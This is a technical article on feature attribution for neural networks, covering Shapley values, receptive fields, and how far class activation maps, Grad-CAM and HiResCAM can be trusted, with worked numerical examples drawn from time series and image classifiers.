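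*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) distinguishes such cases by writing a model's output as a sum of AND interactions, which count only if all their members are present, and OR interactions, which count if at least one member is present. Such a sum can reproduce the model's output however the input is masked. The case where both readings were necessary is a single AND interaction of size 1, and the case where either was enough is a single OR interaction of the same size. The paper also cites evidence that in most deep networks nearly all such interactions are close to zero, so a few combinations may account for most of an output. If that holds for a given network, a short list of combinations could explain its output better than a long list of single features.

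### How much of a split is convention

The network does not determine how to split the score for the readings (1, 1) between the two sensors. An equal split looks natural, but crediting the sensors in a fixed order, the first and then the second, would give them 0 and 1, which also add up to the score.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee argued that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. The attributions must add up to the output, absent features must get nothing, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Sundararajan and Najmi show with a counterexample that these three properties are not enough. Adding features in a fixed order and crediting each with the resulting change in output satisfies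 all three, but if the model multiplies three equal inputs, the last one gets all the credit. Ruling this out requires a fourth property, that interchangeable features get equal shares. This is a reasonable rule for dividing credit, but it is based on fairness and does not describe anything the network did.

Even with this rule, other splits are possible when readings vary continuously. Integrated gradients is a method that raises all readings together from the baseline and adds up each reading's effect along the way. For the readings (3, 2), it gives 3 and −2, while the Shapley values are 2 and −1, and both pairs add up to 1.

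Sundararajan and Najmi's paper compares integrated gradients with Shapley values on the minimum of two variables with the values 5 and 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller variable. The paper reports Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 and finds neither answer obviously superior. But with the zero baseline it specifies, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, because the minimum stays at zero until both variables take their actual values. Its figures would be correct if an absent variable were left out of the minimum. The two methods still disagree after the correction, so the paper's point stands, and the error shows how much Shapley values depend on how an absent variable is treated.

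*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that Shapley values are unique only after one has fixed how to compute the output with some features absent, and that this choice affects the values. In the example, suppose the second sensor's baseline is 1 instead of 0, perhaps because 1 is its usual reading. For the readings (1, 1), switching on the second sensor now changes nothing, so the Shapley values go from 0.5 for each sensor to 1 for the first and 0 for the second, even though the network and the recording are the same.

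Zero is a popular baseline, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that it can produce counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. An accelerometer at rest still registers gravity, so a raw reading of zero on all three axes means free fall rather than a still wrist. Using each feature's average as the baseline avoids this, but any reading equal to the average gets no credit.

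Another approach fills in absent features with values that are typical given the features still present. This accounts for how sensors on the same wrist tend to move together, but it can give credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten variables. This approach gave non-zero attributions to the seven variables that had no influence on the model's output, whereas replacing absent features with a fixed baseline gave them zero.

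### When the combination is the right answer

A single map value shared by two sensors may be appropriate when a class depends on two patterns occurring together, as in Boniol and colleagues' datasets. Neither pattern is informative alone, so it makes no sense to ask which sensor made the difference. Leaving the value undivided is then more accurate than splitting it into 0.5 and 0.5, which would suggest that each sensor independently supplied half of the evidence.

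Dhamdhere and colleagues build this view into their method. If a function is non-zero only when two features are both present, their index gives each feature zero and the pair the full amount, so the readings (1, 1) get 0, 0 and 1. They applied the index to a network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In one review containing the phrase "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation amounted to 78% of the total change in the score. Dividing that amount between the words could make "disappointed" look like praise.

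*Shapley Sets* (2023) also argues for joint credit. Its example is the function $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where each input has a value of 1 and an average of 0. Each input has a Shapley value of 1, yet removing $X_2$ or $X_3$ lowers the output by 2, while removing $X_1$ lowers it by only 1. The paper proposes grouping inputs that interact and giving each group a single attribution. Here $X_2$ and $X_3$ would share an attribution of 2, which is not divided between them.

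Combinations matter in real recordings too. Serramazza and colleagues measured the heights of the shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips on both sides in videos of people lifting a barbell overhead. The elbow and wrist heights together are enough to classify the lifts with high accuracy, but the height of any single joint on one side is not. One of the four classes is an asymmetrical lift, which would be hard to recognise from one arm.

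This defence justifies leaving the value undivided, but it does not help to find which combination of sensors produced it. Six sensors at one time step form 63 possible groups, counting single sensors, and the same map value could come from any of them. Finding the right group requires running the network more times with some of the readings removed.

Interaction scores also depend partly on convention. If an effect occurs only when three features are all present, Dhamdhere and colleagues' index for pairs assigns one third of the effect to each of the three pairs. One can extend the index to groups of three, but the number of scores grows quickly, and interactions among more than three features raise the same problem.

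### When a map value does point to one feature

A map value does identify a single input feature if the input is one series and every filter in every layer is one step long. The value at position $i$ then depends only on the reading $x(i)$, through some function $g$ that is the same everywhere. Setting the reading to zero lowers the class score by

$$\frac{g(x(i)) - g(0)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of positions. Since $g(0)$ and $n$ are constants, the map ranks the readings exactly by removal importance. The readings also do not interact, because each one affects only its own position.

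Such a network would be of little use for most time series, though, because its score is an average over readings taken one by one. Shuffling the time steps would not change the score, so the network could not recognise a sharp drop or a long plateau. Practical networks have longer filters, which mix neighbouring time steps even when there is only one sensor.

With several sensors, a map can at least identify the sensor if no filter ever mixes the series. Boniol and colleagues tested networks of this kind, in which each filter slides along one series at a time and the map has a row for every sensor. The separation has to last until the class score. MCDCNN, one of the networks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues reviewed, filters each series separately in two layers but then joins them in a fully connected layer, where they can interact after all. (It also lacks global average pooling, so it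 has no ordinary class activation map.)

If the series stay separate, the class score is a sum with one part for each sensor, plus a constant. The interaction between any two sensors is then zero, and all the measures above agree, for a given baseline, on how much each sensor contributed. But the network cannot learn a class that depends on a coincidence between sensors, because a sum of separate parts cannot represent that dependence.

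Boniol and colleagues tested networks that process each series separately, using data with ten artificial series. When one class contained patterns that the other lacked, a network reached 100% accuracy, and its maps scored 0.92 for locating the patterns, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.02. When the classes differed only in whether two patterns coincided, the same kind of network reached only 53% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and its maps scored 0.025.

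## How much of the input lies behind one position of the map

Even in a network that never combines data from different sensors, each map value depends on a stretch of time steps or, for a photograph, a region of pixels. The size of this stretch or region, called the receptive field, depends on the length and stride of the filters in each layer. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves between outputs.

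Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work backwards from a single activation in the last layer. Let $r_l$ be the number of positions in layer $l$ on which that activation depends, so $r_L = 1$ for the last layer $L$. If layer $l$ has filters of length $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, then

$$r_{l-1} = k_l + s_l\,(r_l - 1)$$

The first placement of the filter covers $k_l$ positions, and each further placement adds $s_l$. Carrying this down to the input gives

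$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

With five layers of filters of length 3 and stride 1, the receptive field grows from 1 time step to 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. If the recording has 10 sensors and the network mixes them, one map value depends on up to 110 input features. Values near the ends of the recording depend on fewer, because part of their receptive field extends past the recording. Changing only the first layer's stride to 2 would make each later layer add four time steps instead of two, increasing the receptive field to 19 time steps and 190 input features.

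The three-layer network of Wang and colleagues has a receptive field of 14 time steps. On the racket-stroke data, each value on the map would therefore depend on up to 84 of the 180 input features.

Image networks are much deeper, and several of their layers use strides above 1. Araujo and colleagues calculated receptive fields 212 pixels wide for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. These networks usually process photographs 224 pixels wide. In ResNet-101, each of the map's 49 values, even one in a corner, can therefore depend on all 150,528 input features.

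### What stretching the map assumes

To draw a 7 × 7 map over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, software has to stretch each value over a square of 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest map values. The result looks smooth and detailed but contains only 49 independent numbers.

Stretching the map over the image assumes that an activation mainly reflects the pixels beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a crucial assumption of class activation maps and warns that nothing guarantees it. One reason to expect it to be roughly true is that filters respond to a pattern wherever it occurs, so if the object moves by 32 pixels, its activations move by about one position on the map. The map can therefore follow the object even though each activation depends on far more than the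 square of pixels beneath it.

The same textbook gives DeepLab as an example where the assumption visibly fails. This network's filters skip over pixels, and its map for a single object looks like a checkerboard because it takes on the shape of the receptive field.

Stretching can also misplace the heat slightly. Araujo and colleagues' formula and figures for ResNet-101 imply that the receptive fields are centred on pixels 2, 34, 66 and so on, whereas the squares are centred on 15.5, 47.5, 79.5 and so on. The heat then appears about 14 pixels too far down and to the right. For VGG-16 the two sets of centres coincide.

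### Strong influence at the centre, weak influence at the edges

The input features in a receptive field do not all affect the activation equally. In the five-layer example, a time step affects the activation through every path of filter weights that connects the two. From first to last, the 11 time steps have 1, 5, 15, 30, 45, 51, 45, 30, 15, 5 and 1 such paths. If all weights were equal and there were no ReLUs, the middle five time steps would have 83% of the influence and the two outermost together less than 1%.

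Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, under simplifying assumptions, this pattern approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. They call the part of the receptive field with noticeable influence the effective receptive field. In a network they trained to label street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective one was about 100 before training and nearly 150 after.

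In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Bum Jun Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), a separate group from the two Kim groups above, measured how strongly each pixel affects the central position of the last 7 × 7 feature maps. They computed how much a tiny change in each pixel would raise the activations there, averaged this over many bird photographs and fitted a bell curve to the result.

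| Network | Full receptive field (pixels) | Standard deviation of the bell curve, horizontal and vertical (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 and 74 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 and 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 and 62 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 and 61 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 and 59 |

(The full receptive fields differ from those above because the software libraries build these networks slightly differently.)

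A standard deviation of 60 pixels is still nearly twice the width of a 32-pixel square. With this bell curve, only about 5% of the influence within the photograph comes from the square beneath the activation, compared with 2% if the influence were spread evenly. Stretching the map therefore puts the heat near the centre of the influential region, but makes that region look much smaller than it is.

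*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore replaces bilinear interpolation with a bell curve of the measured width around each map value. This shows the region more accurately, but the curve describes the network's average behaviour and cannot show which pixels mattered in a particular photograph.

Older evidence suggests that activations keep much local detail. In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) studied a network much like AlexNet, with receptive fields 163 pixels wide in its fifth and last convolutional layer. They replaced each 16 × 16 pixel patch of a photograph with an average of the patches whose activations were most similar, from a database of at least a million. A bicycle's tyres and a cat's eyes and nose reappeared in the right places. If the activations had represented the whole receptive field evenly,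 the replacements would have resembled random picks from the neighbourhood.

Long and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to name a marked point on an object, such as a cat's left eye, from the activations nearest to it. The fourth layer's activations gave 56% accuracy, compared with 51% for the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image patches. These results show that activations contain detailed information about the centre of the receptive field, but they may also contain information from further away. The network also had only five convolutional layers, which is few by later standards.

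### What FAME found behind single activations

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, studied individual images instead of averages. To find the pixels that influence one position of the last feature maps, they altered the image until the activations at that position approached zero. At each of 500 steps, they computed how every pixel affected the sum of those activations and changed the pixels to reduce that sum, by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. The heatmap for that position shows the total change in each pixel, slightly blurred.

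In a photograph of a bear, some positions in the map from ResNet-101 depended mainly on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large areas of the body and background. Zhang and Günther also compared three face-recognition networks on a face in profile. In the shallowest, IResNet34, each position depended on a fairly fixed region nearby. In the deeper IResNet50 and IResNet101, positions at the top of the map depended on the middle of the face. They conclude that the assumption behind stretching the map fails in deeper networks and that methods based on class activation maps are unreliable.

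The size of the receptive field already made it doubtful that an activation depends only on the pixels beneath it, and a few images are enough to refute that claim. But a few images can't show how often other pixels influence the activation, or how much. Zhang and Günther show heatmaps for single positions but report no measure such as the share of the change that falls outside the square. They tested FAME's explanations of class scores on 5,000 photographs, so a similar measurement for single positions should have been feasible.

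The method may also exaggerate the spread. When Zhang and Günther varied the number of steps, they found that steps beyond about 300 mainly added heat in the background. Changing a pixel can also switch off an activation that the pixel did not help produce. For the filter $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the readings (3, 2), the method would lower the first reading and raise the second by the same amount. Because it ignores the direction of change, it would mark both as equally important, although the second reading reduced the activation.

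The claim that deeper networks draw on wider regions is the weakest part. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, ResNet-34 had a wider effective receptive field than ResNet-101, and going from 50 to 152 layers made no clear difference. They measured only the central position and averaged over photographs, so single positions could still behave as Zhang and Günther describe. But their results are evidence against the claim as a general rule.

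The face-recognition networks also lack global average pooling, so they have no ordinary class activation map. Part of the shift towards the middle of the face is probably geometric, since a wide receptive field at the top of the map extends past the edge of the image, so the only pixels it contains are further down.

### Networks with small receptive fields

One can also build a network in which each map value provably depends only on a small, known patch of the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, did this by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. Their BagNets keep global average pooling and have receptive fields of 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels.

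This makes some odd shortcuts easy to find. The patches with the strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet's. With 33 × 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%, compared with the 92.9% that Kim and colleagues list for an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

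A BagNet also can't use the arrangement of distant parts. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one. When they masked patches in ordinary networks, the combined effect of patches more than 30 pixels apart was nearly the sum of their separate effects in VGG-16, but interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. Small receptive fields therefore remove interactions between distant patches that the better networks use.

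Even in a BagNet, each position of the map depends on a whole patch of pixels. The smallest patch has 81 pixels (243 input features), and the largest has 1,089 pixels (3,267 input features). The network combines these features through many layers with ReLUs, so dividing the position's value among them raises the same difficulties as dividing a value between two sensors.

Neighbouring patches can also overlap heavily. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (Yang, An and Xu, 2022) presents AnchorNet, in which each of 289 map positions corresponds to a patch of 95 × 95 pixels. The patches start 8 pixels apart, so a pixel near the centre of the photograph lies in at least 121 of them, and changing it could alter the map value for each.

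*Localizing Interpretable Multi-scale informative Patches Derived from Media Classification Task* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2020) also includes a text version of an earlier AnchorNet, which judges the sentiment of film reviews using receptive fields of 3, 5 and 7 words. This is similar to the time series case because each word enters the network as 300 numbers. A map value for three words therefore depends on 900 numbers and does not show which word mattered.

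Even with small filters, a value in the map can depend on pixels outside its patch. The 2020 image version contains squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each feature map over all positions and use the averages to rescale the maps. Every activation after such a block therefore depends slightly on the whole photograph, despite the paper's claim that each patch's decision is independent of the others.

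### Tokens and image locations in vision transformers

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In the attention step, each token takes in a weighted mixture of the contents of other tokens. If attention covers the whole image, a token can depend on every pixel after a single layer.

A class activation map can still be computed if the network averages its final tokens and applies class weights. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) draws such maps and states that the tokens "preserve spatial correspondence to image regions". Each token keeps its place in the grid, and the network adds new information to its old content instead of replacing it. But a token's place in the grid does not guarantee that its final content comes from there. The paper's example is also favourable, because it uses Swin, a transformer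 that restricts attention to local windows.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* had less success when it adapted Grad-CAM to a vision transformer and stretched maps of 16 × 16 tokens over the image. Good maps were rare, and the layer that produced them varied from image to image. The review attributes this to the weaker link between tokens and locations. It states that in convolutional networks, two pixels that influence the same activation are at most 7 pixels apart, but that limit applies to a single layer. In a deep convolutional network, the distance can span the whole photograph. The difference is therefore that convolution favours the centre of the receptive field, whereas attention has no built-in preference for nearby patches.

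## Networks without global average pooling: Grad-CAM and its errors

A class activation map needs one weight per filter and class, and a network only has such weights if it ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer. Explaining any other network this way requires replacing its final layers and retraining it. For VGG-16, which ends in three fully connected layers, this raised the share of ILSVRC photographs for which the network's first guess was wrong from 30.4% to 33.4%.

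Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to leave the network as it is. Their method replaces the missing weights with gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes by a tiny amount. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all positions of a feature map, uses the average as the filter's weight, and applies a ReLU to the weighted sum:

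$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}, \qquad G_c(i) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(i)\Big)$$

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass. It can also explain outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to words in image captions and to answers to questions about photographs.

### When Grad-CAM equals the class activation map

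If the network does end in global average pooling and one linear layer, each activation $A_k(i)$ enters the class score once, multiplied by $w_k^c/n$. Its gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)} = \frac{w_k^c}{n}$$

at every position. Averaging $n$ equal numbers changes nothing, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/n$, and the weighted sum is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(i) = \frac{M_c(i)}{n}$$

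Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM is thus the class activation map divided by the number of positions, $n$. Its value at each position is exactly how much the score drops when that position's activations are set to zero. In the toy stroke recogniser, the gradients for the smash are 2/4 = 0.5 for the first filter and −1/4 = −0.25 for the second. The four map values are 0.5, 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the last one into 0. Rescaling the heatmap removes the factor $1/n$.

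The proof requires that the feature maps feed directly into the pooling. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) explained EfficientNets, which normally pool in this way, but took the feature maps from before the last activation function. That function is curved, so its slope differs between positions and the gradients are no longer equal. A network with global average pooling can therefore still give a Grad-CAM map that differs from its class activation map.

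It also matters that $S_c$ is the score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use the gradient of the softmax probability for their brain scans. With pooling and a linear layer, the weights then become

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{P_c}{n}\Big(w_k^c - \sum_j P_j w_k^j\Big)$$

which compares the class with a probability-weighted average of all classes. A shift shared by all classes' weights cancels out here, so this version avoids the ambiguity that affects ordinary maps. But it answers a different question from the map for the score, and two people who both report "Grad-CAM" may have computed different things.

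### Two positions with opposite weights

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every activation, so the same pattern can affect the output differently depending on where it occurs. For example, fast rotation might raise the score for a smash early in the recording and lower it later. Grad-CAM can't represent this because it uses the same weight at every position in a feature map.

Suppose a network has one filter and two positions, with activations 4 and 3, and its fully connected layer gives them the weights +1 and −1. The score is 4 − 3 = 1. The gradients are also +1 and −1, so their average is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank, even though both positions affect the score. Other weights produce other errors:

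| Weights at positions 1 and 2 | Score | What each position adds | Average gradient | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 4 and −3 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| +1 and 0 | 4 | 4 and 0 | 0.5 | 2 and 1.5 |
| +3 and −1 | 9 | 12 and −3 | 1 | 4 and 3 |

In the second row, position 2 has no effect on the score, and in the third it lowers the score. In both rows, it gets three quarters as much heat as position 1. After rescaling, the two heatmaps are identical because they show only the feature map.

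Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They point out that each filter's part of a Grad-CAM map must have the same pattern as its feature map, or the inverted pattern if the weight is negative. Adding up many filters' parts can make the error less obvious, but no filter's part shows a change of sign that the later layers introduced.

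*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes the same limitation by treating Grad-CAM as the explanation of a simpler, linear model whose only inputs are the averages of the feature maps. Activations don't interact in that model, so if the real network's later layers respond to a combination of positions, Grad-CAM cannot attribute importance to the combination.

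Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues provide some evidence of how uneven gradients are in practice. They arranged the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per filter, and measured how well a single pattern over positions, scaled up or down for each filter, could reproduce it. The best such pattern accounted for only 30–35% of the table's sum of squares. Grad-CAM uses a flat pattern, so it can't do better than that. They also prove that this loss limits how well the map's weights can predict the effect of small changes in the activations, but little follows from this about the effect of removing a whole region.

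### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's remedy is to skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the filters:

$$H_c(i) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}\, A_k(i)$$

They prove that this is exact if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Let $w_k^c(i)$ be that layer's weight for filter $k$ at position $i$. The score is then

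$$S_c = b_c + \sum_i \sum_k w_k^c(i)\, A_k(i)$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A_k(i)$ is $w_k^c(i)$, so $H_c(i)$ is what position $i$ adds to the score. The map values and the bias add up to the score, and zeroing the activations at one position lowers the score by exactly the map value there. The third column of the table gives the HiResCAM values for the three networks.

This is the same guarantee that the class activation map has with global average pooling, but in both cases filters at one position can still cancel each other out.

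With global average pooling, the gradients are equal at all positions, so averaging them changes nothing, and HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the class activation map coincide at the last layer. This applies to many popular image networks, among which Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets.

*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) turns malicious programs into images, classifies them with a network based on MobileNetV2, and finds the two methods' heatmaps strikingly similar. MobileNetV2 normally ends in global average pooling, which would explain the similarity. The gradients are then the same at every position of a feature map whatever layers follow the pooling, so the two methods agree even if those layers are complicated enough to make both of them wrong. The paper instead attributes the similarity to the small size of the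 final feature maps, 7 × 7. This is a less convincing explanation, because the methods disagree completely in the two-position example, where the map is much smaller.

### The PASCAL VOC comparison

To measure how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin trained networks in which the two methods could differ. These were variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, each ending in one fully connected layer. They trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs showing objects from 20 classes. They then computed the distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each heatmap and the "locations the model used" for the 1,449 validation photographs.

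For Grad-CAM, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both with the ResNet variant. For HiResCAM, it was 0 for every class in both networks.

Draelos and Carin define the locations used as what each position of the last feature maps adds to the score. This is the HiResCAM map, so the zeros for HiResCAM follow from the definition. The experiment measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM, and it shows that the two differ in trained networks, by amounts that vary a lot between classes. The size of these distances is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of map values.

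The definition also covers only the last feature maps. Draelos and Carin stretch the map to the size of the photograph, as usual, and call this "an acceptable step" because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. Their proof does not cover this step, and an ordinary ResNet-34 has receptive fields wider than the photograph.

They also asked crowd workers to compare the two kinds of heatmap for 250 pairs of a photograph and a class, without revealing which was which. Five workers judged each pair. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18. For sofas, 80% of the answers chose Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% chose HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines.

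Grad-CAM's maps looked more convincing even though the method is less exact, so someone choosing by eye would probably pick it. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging the gradients makes Grad-CAM also highlight positions the network didn't use, and that these positions often happen to be on the object.

### Heat where the network cannot see

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built networks that provably can't use part of the image and checked whether the heatmaps highlighted that part anyway. With this test, they didn't need to define which locations a network uses.

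They began with a theorem about a very small network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters and a ReLU, then max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small block, and finally one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. All other weights are random, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $i$ satisfies

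$$\mathbb{E}[G(i)] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{n}\,\lVert m_i\rVert$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of positions before and after max pooling, and $\lVert m_i\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is entirely black. This is true even in the lower half, even though that half (apart from a narrow strip at the border) cannot affect the score.

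The theorem is weaker than it may sound. The random weights average to zero, so the expected map value before the ReLU is also zero, and it becomes positive only because the ReLU removes the negative half of the cases. Grad-CAM therefore has no special tendency to highlight what the network can't see. It matters more that the expected heat depends only on the patch. If the same patch appears once in each half, both copies get the same expected heat, although only one can influence the score.

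The theorem also describes an untrained network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend this by citing research on when training leaves the weights close to their starting values. They defend the single linear layer by noting that most networks since ResNet have one. This second defense is weak because ResNets pool their feature maps first, and in that case Grad-CAM makes no such error at the last layer.

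Their experiment with a trained network is stronger evidence. They modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps had 14 × 14 positions, fixed the first fully connected layer's weights for the lower nine rows at zero, and trained the network on ImageNet. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the fixed zeros, so it was still a realistic classifier.

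The receptive fields of the upper five rows extend downwards, so the network could still use most of the photograph. Only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) were outside these receptive fields.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unreachable part. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. For STACK-GEN, whose images look more natural, they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another and cropped the results to fit.

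They compared eight methods, seven of which use one weight per feature map. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the summed squared values in the unreachable area and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The table shows the average ratio, multiplied by 100.

| Method | What each feature map's weight depends on | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
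| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting strong activations more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients and higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | Score after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score after zeroing the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for weights whose map, used as a mask, keeps the score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
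| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, regardless of class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | No single weight; a separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each score is 100 times the square root of the unreachable area's share of the heatmap's summed squares, not a share of the total heat. A score of 22.7 therefore means that only about 5% of the summed squares lie in that area. A completely even heatmap would score 49 (100 × √0.24), so Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a heatmap that explains nothing. Grad-CAM's scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX, so gaps of a point or two between methods mean little.

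Ablation-CAM uses no gradients. It removes a feature map, runs the remaining layers again and measures the effect on the score. But a weight that is correct for the whole feature map can still be wrong for a particular position. In the two-position network with weights +1 and 0, removing the feature map lowers the score from 4 to 0. Ablation-CAM divides this drop by the original score, which gives a weight of 1 and a map of 4 and 3. The second position gets a value of 3 even though the network ignores it. A more accurate estimate of the weight can't correct this error, because the two positions need different weights.

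The test images are designed to be a hard case. An animal in the unreachable area makes the filters there respond strongly, and few ordinary networks have a sharp boundary between positions they use and positions they ignore. The experiment shows that the error can be large in an accurate network, but it doesn't measure how large the error usually is.

### Blank areas that the network can see

HiResCAM's zeros again follow from its construction. A position with no connection to the later layers has a gradient of zero, so HiResCAM gives it no heat, however many layers follow. This holds even though Draelos and Carin's proof does not apply to the masked network, because that network has three fully connected layers.

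The same property causes the opposite error. The nine lower rows of the HiResCAM map are all zero and, once the map is stretched, leave 61% of the photograph blank. These zeros are exactly right for the last feature maps but can be wrong for the photograph, because only 24% of it is out of the network's reach. The remaining 37% lies beneath disconnected positions but inside the receptive fields of connected ones, so the network can use it. It probably does, since ImageNet photographs usually show the object in the middle, which is in the blank area.

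### Several fully connected layers

With two or more fully connected layers, HiResCAM can also be wrong about the last feature maps themselves. Eshghi and colleagues note that gradients measure local sensitivity, which need not match an activation's contribution, and that they can vanish when a response saturates. Suppose the later layers compute

$$S = A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - 1)$$

from a single activation $A$. The score rises with $A$ up to 1 and then stays there. If $A = 2$, the gradient is zero and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are blank, but removing the activation lowers the score from 1 to 0.

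The sign can be wrong as well. If the layers compute

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A) + \mathrm{ReLU}(A - 1)$$

and $A = 1.5$, the score is 0.5, the gradient is 1 and both maps show a value of 1.5 in favour of the class. Yet removing the activation raises the score to 1.

Draelos and Carin acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to such networks, or to earlier layers of any network. They knew of no gradient method that gives consistently class-specific maps with a guarantee for every architecture, and they argue that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful. A test can still show that a method is unfaithful, as the test with the masked network did. Without global average pooling, even the claim that a highlighted position mattered needs a proof for that type of network or a test on that particular network.

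The most direct test is to set all activations at one position in the last convolutional layer to zero and run the remaining layers again. For a 14 × 14 map, this takes 196 short runs. Each result is correct for its position alone, but the results need not add up to the score, because positions can now interact, just as two sensors that share a filter can.

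## Networks redesigned to give each input dimension its own map

Zeroing the activations at one time step can show that the time step mattered, but not which sensor did, because an ordinary network adds up all its sensors in the first layer. Several groups have therefore changed the network so that its map has a row for every input dimension. It is hard to keep these rows separate while still letting the network compare sensors.

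### Filters that cover one sensor at a time

The simplest redesign is the network already described whose filters slide along one series at a time. Boniol and colleagues call it cCNN. For a racket stroke, every feature map then has 6 rows of 30 values instead of a single row, and so does the class activation map, which they call cCAM. Global average pooling now averages over the rows as well as the time steps. With $D$ input dimensions and $n$ time steps, the class score is

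$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Dn}\sum_{d}\sum_{i} M_c(d,i)$$

Row $d$ depends on sensor $d$ alone, so adding up the row and dividing by $Dn$ gives exactly that sensor's part of the score.

With this design, the network can't learn a class that depends on two sensors together, as the experiments with coinciding patterns showed. The same filters also slide along every series, and the pooling averages over all of them, so swapping two series leaves the score unchanged. A cCNN therefore can't distinguish a jolt along the x axis from the same jolt along the y axis.

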